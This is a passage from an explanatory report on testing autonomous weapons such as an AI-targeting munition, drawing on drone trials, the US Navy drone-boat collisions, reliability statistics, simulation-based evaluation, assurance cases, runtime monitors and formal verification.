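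By September the YFQ-42A was flying beside crewed fighters, but real teaming trials were still to come (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*). The Air Force also planned to include its uncrewed fighters in a large exercise, Emerald Flag (Trevithick, 2026, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*). On 1 December Stassis (2026) reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* that the YFQ-42A had fired an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay, again at a digital target. Four of the aircraft are now in their largest evaluations so far (Aviation Week, *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*).

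There are few detailed public accounts of comparable trials in other countries. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) describes a doctoral project with Brazilian state funding that produced simulated fighters whose cooperative tactics human pilots recognised from their own training. The next step is to test the software with real hardware, so the project has not yet completed the first stage in the table.

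### The drone-boat collisions

US Navy trials of autonomous boats went less well. In July 2025, during a test off California, one boat stopped unexpectedly. While officials were trying to fix the software, a second boat ran into its side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water, according to Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) called it apparently the first high-profile accident of its kind. A few weeks earlier, an autonomous boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. Rescuers recovered the captain from the water, and he declined medical attention.

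A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures combined with human error. Part of the problem was communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Pentagon paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with one of those suppliers, L3Harris, which said it stood behind its product. The Navy and the two boatbuilders declined to comment, so the public explanation comes largely from anonymous sources.

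In April the Navy office that buys these boats had announced a successful demonstration of software that controls one of the two types involved. A demonstration usually shows that a system can work in conditions its organisers have chosen, but a test should also include awkward ones, such as another boat lying motionless ahead. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that integration testing alone may not reveal everything that can happen when systems work together in the field. Testers of the munition therefore need to launch several at once and check what the others do when one loses its link.

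### What ranges cannot reproduce

In a presentation published by SERC (2024), a university research centre, the Pentagon's operational test office lists environments that are physically hard to replicate among its main challenges. Several of them matter for the munition.

Testers cannot send an armed munition over people who have not agreed to take part. They can use empty buses, dummies and volunteers, but volunteers know about the test and follow a script, so they probably won't load a tractor with furniture, tow a broken-down car and stop under a tree when they hear an aircraft. Testers can use an unarmed surrogate to film some of this variety in real traffic, though farmers in peacetime drive differently from families escaping an attack.

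Dense jamming is difficult to stage because a strong signal can disrupt civilian aircraft and phones far outside the range. An enemy may also be listening, and would learn which kinds of jamming the munition resists. Engineers can jam the munition inside a shielded room instead, but it cannot fly there.

The team playing the enemy also has less reason to win than a real enemy. It may have two weeks to prepare, a small budget and strict safety rules, while a real army can study captured munitions for months. The Department of Defense guidebook says that operational tests may not fully represent threats. Testers could narrow the gap by giving the team a munition to take apart, money for materials and a reward for every wrong attack it causes.

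Repeated use also makes a range less informative. If the developer retrains the recogniser on video from earlier trials, the recogniser may learn the range's roads, tree lines and target vehicles. Its score would then rise more on that range than elsewhere, so the final trials should take place somewhere new.

### Combat as a test

Some people conclude that war is a better test than a range because it supplies everything a range lacks. Ukraine's sea drones, which cost about $250,000 each, have effectively neutralised Russia's Black Sea Fleet, according to Dawn. Few trials could have shown their military value so convincingly. Combat also gives engineers quick feedback, and according to the test office's presentation, the side that improves its software most quickly and reliably will have the advantage in future wars. Delay can also harm people, because soldiers without the new munition have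 to fight with something else, which may be less accurate.

Ukraine's sea drones are mostly remote-controlled, so their success is good evidence that the boats, explosives and tactics work, but weak evidence that software that chooses its own targets would work.

Combat is also hard to record. Suppose soldiers launch 100 munitions and receive video up to the moment of impact from 60, of which 54 hit a permitted target. The success rate is 90% among those 60, but the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 54% to 94%, because the other 40 lost their radio links and destroyed their logs when they exploded. The missing cases probably include a higher share of failures, because jamming can both cut the link and falsify the munition's position reading. Even a clear video may not show who was inside a targeted vehicle. Soldiers also choose when to launch, so the results may come mostly from easy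 conditions.

The strongest objection is that other people bear the risk. In the example with 2 armoured vehicles among 100, about a third of the vehicles the munition flagged were civilian. Testers can discover that on a range with empty buses, but in combat the first sign of the problem may be an attack on a full one. The owner also needs evidence for the weapons review before the munition goes to war, so combat results come too late.

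Live trials are still useful after deployment because, according to the guidebook, many of the worst failures are too rare to show up earlier. If soldiers report that the munition keeps diving on burnt-out tanks, testers can put wrecks on the range, vary the light and the angle, and measure how often the munition dives on them.

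## How much a limited number of tests can prove

A munition that fails on average once in every 20 shots has a 21% chance of getting through 30 live shots without a failure. A clean record therefore can't show that a weapon never fails, but it limits how high the failure rate could plausibly be.

### Trials without a failure

If *p* is the true chance of failure in one trial and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is

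(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Testers usually ask which failure rates would make such a clean record surprising, and by convention they draw the line at a 5% chance. To claim at 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than *p*, they need (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. Dividing 3 by the limit gives approximately the number of trials needed. Thirty live shots without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 9.5%.

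Failures raise the number of trials needed:

| Claimed limit on the failure rate | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The munition has to break off in at least 99 of 100 trials when the stop order arrives in time. Showing this at 95% confidence takes 299 faultless trials, or 25 of the 30 days on the range at 12 passes a day. Showing at the same confidence that it crosses the edge of the box in no more than 1 mission in 1,000, as the rule requires, would take 2,995 missions without a crossing, or about 1,500 hours of flying. The recogniser is much easier to test because images cost little. But to show with 95% confidence that it wrongly flags at most 0.1% of civilian vehicles, testers could allow only 4 wrong flags in 10,000 independent images. Allowing 10 would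 show only that the rate observed in the test was within the limit.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that this kind of 95% confidence describes how hard the test would be for a bad system to pass. If the failure rate were above the limit, a clean record would occur at most 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the weapon meets the limit, because that probability would also depend on what the testers knew beforehand.

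A demanding test also rejects good weapons. A munition with a failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a failure rate of about 0.017%. A programme office that wants good designs to pass has to pay for a longer test that allows a few failures.

Testers have to choose the number of trials and the number of failures allowed in advance. If they plan 299 trials, see one failure and only then decide to continue to 473, a munition that fails 1% of the time can pass with either no failures in 299 trials or one in 473. Its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. If engineers repair the fault instead, the count should normally start again from zero, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

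### The 1993 papers

Two papers published in 1993 used this kind of arithmetic to argue that nobody could demonstrate the reliability then required of some software. Littlewood and Strigini wrote one of them in response to requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours, as they recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011).

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour mission. A single copy would run for an average of about 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of about 114 years to appear.

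Extrapolating from past failures may not shorten testing enough to make it practical. As engineers find and fix bugs, failures become rarer, and a reliability growth model projects that trend forward. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to six experimental programs and assumed that the trend would continue perfectly. For one program, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

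*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the same diminishing returns in a real command and control system. Between the system's 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. The paper also warns that a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it fixes.

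If an observer has no earlier knowledge of a system and it runs for *t* hours without a failure, there is an even chance that it will run for the next *t* hours without one. Thirty faultless half-hour missions would therefore give a munition an even chance of flying another 15 hours without a failure.

A munition could be allowed to attack only if two separately built recognisers both flag the target. Testing each recogniser separately would then be enough only if their errors were independent. In that case, if each wrongly flagged 1% of civilian vehicles, both would flag the same vehicle only 0.01% of the time, and testers could check the 1% limit with a few hundred images for each recogniser. Both papers reject the assumption of independence. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one software version makes a failure by the other more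 likely. For example, a combine harvester half hidden by dust may well fool both recognisers.

The munition's limits are far less strict than one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because protection from the enemy competes with protection from the system's own faults. Butler and Finelli also accept that tests can establish very high reliability when a system rarely receives inputs in use but testers can supply them quickly. At one trial a minute, for example, engineers could send 2,995 stop orders to the munition's electronics on a bench in about 50 hours. They would still need flights to show that the radio and the aircraft behave the same way in the air.

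### Using earlier evidence

Before the live shots, testers have already seen the design and the results from sandbox tests and simulations. Bayesian statistics lets them use this evidence to set a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. They then update the prior with the results of the live shots.

A complete prior is hard to justify, and the choice can decide the result when there are few or no failures. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask for less. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a probability *θ* that the failure rate is at or below some ambitious target *ε*, and a lowest rate that is physically plausible. The method then considers every prior that fits these statements and uses the one least favourable to the system. After *n* trials without a failure, confidence that the failure rate is below a required limit *p* is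 at least

*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

Suppose the assessor is 90% sure before the trials that the munition fails at most 0.1% of the time, and the requirement is a failure rate of at most 1%. The formula gives 95% confidence that the munition meets the requirement after 83 trials without a failure, compared with 299 under the classical method. If the assessor is 80% sure beforehand, the number rises to 173. At 50% it rises to 326, more than under the classical method, because the formula assumes that a bad munition would fail only slightly more often than the limit allows and so be hard to detect.

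*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that strong prior confidence could reduce the test mileage for self-driving cars to a feasible level. But most of the final confidence then comes from the prior. In the example, 30 faultless live shots raise confidence in the munition only from 90% to about 92%.

The 90% therefore needs its own justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it partly on the fraction of similar systems with similar checks that met their targets, and partly on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as the code that keeps the munition in its box. A new learned recogniser may have little relevant history. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After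 four successes, that is only 5 in 6. Littlewood and Strigini expected that combining good development records with long testing would help, but not dramatically.

Assessors must also avoid counting evidence twice. If the 90% already reflects 10,000 sandbox images, they can't add those images to the trials afterwards.

A single failure can undo a strong prior. If one of the 83 trials fails, the guaranteed confidence under Zhao and colleagues' method drops from 95% to about 17% for an assessor who had allowed for failure rates as low as 1 in 10,000, and to about 0.2% for one who had allowed for rates as low as 1 in a million. The drop is this large because, under the least favourable prior, a good munition would almost never fail, so even one failure is strong evidence of a bad one.

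*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) extended the method to classifiers that can make two kinds of error. Its example is a monitor in a self-driving car, which may intervene when it shouldn't or fail to intervene when it should. An assessor who knew only that one failure had occurred could regain 95% confidence through more testing. An assessor with the same prior knowledge who also knew which kind of failure it was could fall to zero confidence and never recover, because that prior knowledge left open the possibility that a good monitor would practically never make that kind of error.

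The second assessor could recover only by justifying a minimum rate for each kind of error beforehand. Salako and Muhammad conclude that coarse records can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when an assessor tries to be cautious. The munition's log should therefore record whether each failure was a missed tank or a wrongly flagged bus, and assessors should collect evidence on how often each error occurs before the trials begin.

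Salako and Muhammad also describe formal interviews that turn expert judgement into probabilities, a technique used in nuclear risk assessment. They accept that the same evidence may support more than one prior, and recommend recalculating the result with other defensible values. For the munition, officials should see the figures for 80% and 50% as well as for 90%.

### Stretching live data with simulation

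Simulation can also make each live trial more informative. In a technique called control variates, testers fly a set of live missions and simulate each one under the same conditions. They then simulate many more missions across the same range of conditions.

Suppose the munition misses its aim point by an average of 4.0 m in 30 live dives, and by 3.0 m in simulations of those dives. In 10,000 further simulated dives, the average miss is 3.5 m, so the 30 live dives were evidently a little easier than usual. If each extra metre of simulated miss goes with 1.2 m of real miss, testers should raise the live estimate by 1.2 × 0.5 m, to 4.6 m. The simulation understates the miss by about a metre, but this does not affect the correction because testers use only the difference between the two simulated averages.

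The gain depends on how closely the live and simulated results rise and fall together. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with *n* paired missions, *k* extra simulated ones and a correlation of *ρ*, the method multiplies the variance of the estimate by

1 − *ρ*² × *k*/(*k* + *n*).

Variance measures how much the estimate would vary if testers repeated the tests. If the correlation between live and simulated results is 0.9 and simulated runs are plentiful, the variance approaches 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 of its value without simulation, so 30 live missions give about the same precision as 158 live missions alone. With only 300 extra simulated missions, the equivalent is about 114. The correlation matters much more than the number of runs. Even with unlimited simulation, 30 live missions are equivalent to only 59 at a correlation of 0.7, and 40 at 0.5.

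Luo and colleagues, most of them at the chipmaker Nvidia, tested the method on self-driving cars and a four-legged robot. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) used a related method, prediction-powered inference, to test two learned controllers for a robot arm that picks up objects. The second controller was a general-purpose model called π0.

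| Test | Correlation | Paired live tests | Measured benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's distance from other vehicles at intersections (Luo and colleagues) | 0.995 | 138 | As precise as 807 live tests |
| Four-legged robot's speed error (Luo and colleagues) | 0.07 | 200 | Variance 0.3% lower |
| Robot arm, first controller (Badithela and colleagues) | 0.72 | 60 | Over 25% fewer live tests |
| Robot arm, π0 (Badithela and colleagues) | 0.59 | 60 | Over 20% fewer live tests |
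| Robot arm, π0, one starting position removed (Badithela and colleagues) | −0.05 | 60 | None |

The impressive result for cars came from a simulator that had reconstructed the same road scenes the cars had recorded. A munition's simulator would need similarly detailed logs of each flight to come close to that result. For the robot, Luo and colleagues trained a small model to predict real results from simulated ones, which raised the correlation to 0.62. The variance still fell by only about 6%, partly because they had to use some of their paired tests to train the model.

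The robot arm is probably a better guide to what a weapon programme could expect. At a correlation of 0.72, the formula predicts that nearly half the live tests could be avoided, about twice the reduction Badithela and colleagues measured. One likely reason is that their method produces margins of error that remain valid for small samples. They warn that the margins from control variates can be too narrow when there are few live tests, and in their experiments the problem sometimes worsened as they added simulations. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) has since applied prediction-powered inference to delicate manipulation by robots, again using live tests to correct the simulator's bias.

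### Where simulation does not help

The method does not work when no live test has failed. If all 30 live shots succeed, the live results do not vary, so testers cannot calculate their correlation with anything. They can still claim only that the failure rate is below about 9.5%. It would be wrong to borrow a correlation of 0.9 from another measurement, treat the 30 shots as 158, and claim a failure rate below 1.9%.

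Testers can compare quantities that vary even among successful missions, such as distance from the aim point or from the edge of the box. But Luo and colleagues caution that their method estimates averages, while safety often depends on rare extremes. A munition that stays 400 m inside the box on average may still leave it once in 200 missions.

High correlations are also hard to achieve for rare failures. Suppose the real and simulated munitions each fail in 1% of missions, but only half of those failures occur in the same missions. The correlation is then about 0.5, so adding simulation helps at most as much as running a third more live missions. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) notes that methods for estimating averages are inefficient at finding rare failures, and instead uses simulation to choose the live tests most likely to reveal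 new ones. This is a better use of a few live shots if the aim is to repair the weapon. However, tests chosen this way will produce failures more often than normal use, so testers can't estimate the weapon's normal failure rate directly from them.

A correlation measured in one set of conditions may also not hold in another. In the robot arm experiment, the correlation between simulated and real results disappeared when one of the four starting positions was removed. That position had produced most of the agreement because it was hard in both simulation and reality. The simulator could not predict the smaller differences among the other three.

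Extra simulated missions can mislead if they cover conditions that the live tests left out. Suppose 30% of missions take place in fog, where the munition fails 40% of the time but the simulation predicts 10%. In clear air both rates are 2%. If testers fly live only in clear air, their results will match the simulation perfectly, and they will estimate an overall failure rate of 4.4% when the true rate is 13.4%. To avoid this, Badithela and colleagues chose their live tests at random from the full set of conditions. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* concludes that such methods depend on explicit assumptions and do not provide a general confidence score for simulation.

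### Assumptions that field use breaks

All these calculations assume independent trials, a fixed system and tests that represent the conditions of use.

Trials are rarely independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several reasons why failures cluster. A system may remain in a difficult situation for some time, an error may corrupt its internal state, or its surroundings may become steadily harder. Successes can cluster too. If testers make 300 passes as 30 flights of ten, each over one vehicle in one kind of light, the ten results from a flight will tend to be alike. With a correlation of 0.5 between passes on the same flight, the 300 passes provide only as much evidence as about 55 independent ones. If there were no failures, the results would then support a failure rate below about 5%, instead of 1%.

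Salako and Zhao extended conservative Bayesian inference to cover doubt about whether trial outcomes are independent. They found that a few failures can sometimes justify more confidence than none, because a long clean record may mean only that the trials resembled one another, whereas isolated failures are some evidence that outcomes do not cluster. They also found that if an assessor starts with too little confidence in a system, further successes can eventually reduce that confidence. They consider testing futile in such cases, so the programme office should obtain stronger evidence from design and analysis before it reserves a test range.

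The system also has to stay the same between tests. If engineers change the software after every flight, each version has at most one faultless flight, which supports only the claim that its failure rate is below 95%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a constant failure rate may still be a reasonable approximation if a simple, unchanging safety subsystem prevents most accidents. This could apply to the munition leaving its box, but not to its choice of target. For a system that keeps learning in service, the Department of Defense autonomy guidebook describes test results as only a snapshot. Its example is a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces, including ones it could safely cross.

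Finally, testers have to draw their trials from the conditions of use, in the same proportions as those conditions occur. The guidebook estimates that an autonomous system could face billions or trillions of combinations of conditions, and notes that repeating one many times does not test the others. The 299 trials need not include every combination, because a random sample can represent a very large set. But range trials are seldom random, because good experiments deliberately include many hard cases.

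As with the extra fog in simulated missions, testers can correct for this if they know the real mix of conditions. In the invented experiment with low sun, nets and decoys, the munition chose correctly in 60 of 80 passes, or 75%. If 90% of real missions had a high sun and no nets, and the rest were spread evenly over the other combinations, the same results would imply a correct choice in about 92% of missions. That figure applies only while the mix stays the same, and in war the enemy can influence it. If the enemy learned to hide every tank under a net and move only when the sun was low, the figure would fall to 35%.

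## Joining the evidence into an assurance case

When officials decide whether to approve the munition, they may have scores from 10,000 images, results from thousands of simulated missions and video from 360 live passes. No single result proves the claim that the munition attacks only armoured vehicles, and each depends on assumptions the testers made. An assurance case connects the results to the claim and states those assumptions. Engineers often call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

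### The parts of a case

- Top claim: the statement that officials have to accept or reject, with the conditions in which it applies.
- Sub-claims: smaller statements that together would make the top claim true, each narrow enough to check.
- Evidence: test results, analyses, design documents and other records.
- Argument: the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the sub-claims and from there to the top claim.
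- Assumptions: things that must be true for the reasoning to work, but that the case does not itself prove.
- Defeaters: recorded reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning, with the response to each.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* distinguishes rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe a claim is false, such as a video of the munition flagging a bus. An undercutting defeater only removes a reason to believe the claim. If testers discover that many of their test images have near-copies in the training data, the recogniser may still be as good as its score suggests, but the score no longer shows this.

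Kapusta and colleagues propose the same top claim for every AI-enabled system the Pentagon buys: within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks, throughout its life. Before testing, the programme office breaks the claim into sub-claims and decides what evidence each needs and how reviewers will accept the case. Engineers then test, fix what they find and check the fixes until the reviewers accept the top claim. The owner then has to keep the case valid while the system is in service.

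One reason to have a single case is that specialists tend to check only their own part of a system. For the munition, a security team might confirm that nobody can break into the radio while a safety board confirms that the fuse is reliable. Neither would notice that a pattern painted on a bus makes the recogniser flag the bus. The framework does not set an acceptable level of risk or specify which tests to use, so the programme office has to decide both.

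### A case for the munition

No evidence could show that the munition will only ever attack armoured vehicles, so the top claim has to include operating conditions and an error limit. It might be that, in daylight on open farmland, the munition attacks only vehicles it has flagged as armoured and wrongly flags at most 0.1% of civilian vehicles over a full mission. Armoured ambulances would need a similar case with a stricter limit.

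| Sub-claim | Main evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The 0.1% limit is strict enough | Weapons review, estimates of traffic | At least 2 in 100 vehicles are armoured |
| The recogniser meets the limit on unseen images | Sandbox: 4 wrong flags in 10,000 images | The images match what the munition's camera sees |
| It meets the limit over whole missions | Simulation: 10,000 missions | The simulated camera and delays are realistic |
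| The real munition behaves as simulated | Live trials: 360 passes over civilian vehicles, no wrong flags | Vehicles on the range resemble those in war |
| The munition dives only at a vehicle it has flagged | Code analysis, live dives | Vehicles are far enough apart to track separately |
| The munition attacks only within its operating envelope | Tests of its light sensor, launch rules | Crews can recognise unsuitable terrain |
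| Each munition carries the approved software | Matching hash | The check covers all the software that affects targeting |

The top claim is true only if all seven sub-claims are true. Even with a perfect recogniser, the munition could hit a bus if the bus passed close to a flagged tank and the tracking software switched from the tank to the bus.

The sandbox supplies enough cases to support a wrong-flag rate as low as 0.1%, but only for separate images. The simulation has to show that the rate stays within the limit when the munition sees the same vehicle repeatedly during a flight. The live trials check both against reality but are too few to establish 0.1% directly. Even if the passes are independent, 360 of them without a wrong flag support only a rate below about 0.8%.

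The sub-claim about the recogniser needs a detailed case of its own. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook recommends a method for this called AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out in six stages:

1. Decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet.
2. Turn them into requirements for the model, such as a maximum rate of wrong flags.
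3. Show that the data are suitable.
4. Justify how the developers built and trained the model.
5. Verify the finished model independently of its developers.
6. Put it into the complete system and test it again.

Each stage comes with a template for the argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) reports that the whole process produces 34 items of evidence, and applies the process to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians.

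AMLAS covers only the learned component and focuses on models trained on labelled data before use. It assumes that the safety requirements for the whole system are correct, so the larger case has to show that they are. It also requires evidence that the test platform represents the real one, but gives no template for that part of the argument. For the munition, that part would have to address the simulation gap and the differences between a test range and a war.

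Hawkins and colleagues also want the system to check that its important assumptions still hold while it operates. In their example, developers assume that a self-driving car will use its pedestrian detector only in daylight, so the car measures the light and hands control to the driver when it gets too dark. The munition has no driver to take over, so it would have to abandon its attack.

### When one assumption fails

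Suppose the manufacturer changes the munition's lens after the testers have recorded their images, and the new lens produces more glare. The software is the same, so the hash still matches. But the 10,000 images no longer represent what the munition's camera records. The simulation engineers had also used the old lens to calibrate their simulated camera, so their 10,000 missions lose much of their value too. The two sources of evidence were not independent, because both relied on the old lens.

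If the live trials used the new lens, their results still count. The munition may be as accurate as before, but with those trials alone the owner can show only that its wrong-flag rate is below about 0.8%, which is eight times the limit. Where 2 vehicles in 100 are armoured, the share of flagged vehicles that could be civilian rises from about 5% to about 30%.

The written case helps engineers find everything that depended on the old lens. They could then photograph several thousand scenes through both lenses and compare the recogniser's outputs. If the outputs almost never differ, the earlier results regain most of their value. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) requires teams that test an AI system outside the final operational system to analyse, understand and mitigate the differences.

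Other failures can leave the test results valid but make the limit too loose. If only 1 vehicle in 200 is armoured, the recogniser can still meet its 0.1% false-alarm limit, but about 17% of the vehicles it flags will be civilian.

### Runtime assurance

The evidence so far comes mostly from samples. Runtime assurance reduces the need for samples by adding a simple monitor that can overrule the AI when it is about to leave safe limits. The guidebook calls the monitor a deterministic "wrapper", meaning that it always responds to the same input in the same way.

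The rule that the munition must stay inside its box suits this method well. Several times a second, the monitor could compare the munition's distance from the edge, *d*, with the distance it needs to turn away. It would take control when

*d* ≤ *vt* + *e*,

where *v* is the speed over the ground, *t* the time needed to turn and *e* the largest expected position error. In still air this gives the 141 m worked out earlier, but with a 30 km/h tailwind the monitor steps in at about 174 m. A fixed line 150 m inside the edge would be too late in that wind.

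With this monitor, engineers have to show that the monitor calculates correctly, that no other software can block it, that the munition can turn in 4 seconds and that its position is accurate to within 30 m. They don't have to prove that the software planning the search will always choose a safe route. They can check the monitor's calculation by reading a short piece of code. To stop other software from interfering, the guidebook recommends code isolation, which keeps safety-critical software separate from the rest.

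The position fix remains the weak point. If an enemy shifts it by 500 m, the monitor will keep the munition inside the wrong box. Engineers could compare satellite navigation with the munition's motion sensors, but they would have to show that this comparison works. The guidebook also warns that safe limits can be hard to define when many conditions matter at once, and that the monitor uses computing power and needs its own verification and validation.

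Published flight evidence for such monitors is still limited. Even if the 14 successful tests of the X-62A's monitor had been independent random trials, they would support only the claim that its failure rate is below about 19%. Most of the confidence in a monitor therefore has to come from its simplicity.

Runtime assurance helps much less with recognising a tank. The monitor can measure the distance to the edge, but it has no comparable measurement of whether a vehicle is armoured. A monitor that could tell tanks from buses would be a second recogniser, and testers would have to judge it with thousands of images, like the first. Simple rules can still prevent some mistakes. One rule could block attacks on anything less than 5 m long, which would protect most small cars but not a 12 m bus. Another could block attacks near a hospital marked on the munition's map. Hawkins and colleagues suggest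 checking whether the incoming data resemble the training data, but an image of a tractor can pass that check and still get the wrong label.

### Formal proof

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a design has a stated property for every input within stated bounds. The guidebook describes several methods. In model checking, software explores every state of a simplified model of the system. In theorem proving, engineers use software to build a mathematical proof. Static analysis examines code without running it.

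The stop order is a good candidate for model checking. Suppose the munition's control logic has five modes (such as searching, diving and breaking off), two states of the radio link, two for whether a stop order has arrived, three for its position relative to the edge and two for whether its time has run out. That makes 120 combinations. A model checker can examine all of them, and every step between them, to see whether the munition ever continues a dive after receiving a stop order in time. It might find a fault that live trials could easily miss, such as the software switching to its lost-link routine and losing the order when the link drops just as the order arrives.

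The proof covers only the model and its bounds. If engineers prove that the munition turns in time whenever its position error is 30 m or less, the proof is still correct when the error is 200 m, but it no longer applies. The proof also does not show that the fins will move. The guidebook notes that formal methods need specialists, become expensive for large systems and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world.

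Proving that the recogniser flags only armoured vehicles poses a more basic problem, because engineers would need a mathematical definition of which images show one. They use a learned model largely because they lack that definition.

Researchers can prove narrower properties instead. One is local robustness, which means that the model gives the same answer for every image sufficiently close to a given one:

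*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) whenever no pixel of *x*′ differs from *x* by more than *ε*.

Here *f* is the recogniser, *x* the original image and *ε* the largest permitted change. Even for one photograph, this covers far more images than anyone could test, but they all look very similar. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a model's robustness to pixel changes below 0.06 reveals little about how it performs in rain. Putting a net over the turret or moving the camera one metre to the left can also change many pixels by more than that.

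Proofs are more useful for networks with a few physically meaningful inputs. Hawkins and colleagues cite a neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a system that advises uncrewed aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its inputs are quantities such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. Researchers verified that the network's alerts were consistent across regions of these inputs. Researchers working on an uncrewed aircraft control system used a tool called DeepSafe to find regions in which the advice was always a weak left turn. These results cover whole ranges of flight conditions, which no number of separate tests could do, but they are much narrower than a claim about recognising tanks in photographs.

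### The risk of confirming what the authors already believe

An assurance case can look complete because the people who wrote it looked only for supporting evidence. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and missed the key dangers. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed "prior assumptions of safety" among the failings and described a culture of "paper safety".

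*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) reports a similar criticism from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. For example, a team asked to show that the munition attacks only armoured vehicles might collect thousands of pictures of tanks, cars and buses and never think of combine harvesters. Each result would be accurate, but the conclusion would still be wrong. The abstract of *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

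Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, two of whom helped write AMLAS, defend safety cases but call the risk of confirmation bias credible. They reject the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, and note that the same doubts about effectiveness apply to every other safety activity.

One remedy is to have people argue the opposite. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends that writers of assurance cases search for defeaters and build counter-cases. A separate team could spend a month arguing that the munition will attack civilian vehicles within its operating envelope. The team would then have good reason to look for harvesters, families fleeing along farm tracks and buses fitted with sheet metal. Haddon-Cave's review recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", which would at least change how writers see the document.

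The team then has to deal with each objection, or "defeater". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes gathering evidence to refute or sustain each one. If testers find that the munition often flags buses with sheet metal on their sides, the defeater stands, and the owner has to change the weapon or narrow the claim. Some doubts will remain, such as whether an enemy will invent a disguise that nobody tried. The case is complete only when the team has refuted each doubt or openly accepted that it remains.

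Records of these arguments are often poor. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for a good record. The record should state who raised the doubt, which version of the system it concerns, where it applies and what risk remains after any fix. They also recommend keeping rejected objections, so that later reviewers can see why the team dismissed them. They tried their record format, the defeater card, on two example systems but have not yet studied whether it helps users find more problems.

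There is some evidence that looking for defeaters helps. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. Twelve had used defeaters and generally found them valuable. One said that their organisation's first attempt at using them revealed about 25 problems that its earlier safety cases had missed, around 12 of which were hard to fix. This is encouraging, but it is one person's recollection, with no comparison group to show what an ordinary extra review would have found. *Differential Bias* (2022) cites a 2012 study in which people who tended to read selectively made better decisions after seeing counterarguments. This supports the general idea, but not its use on weapons.

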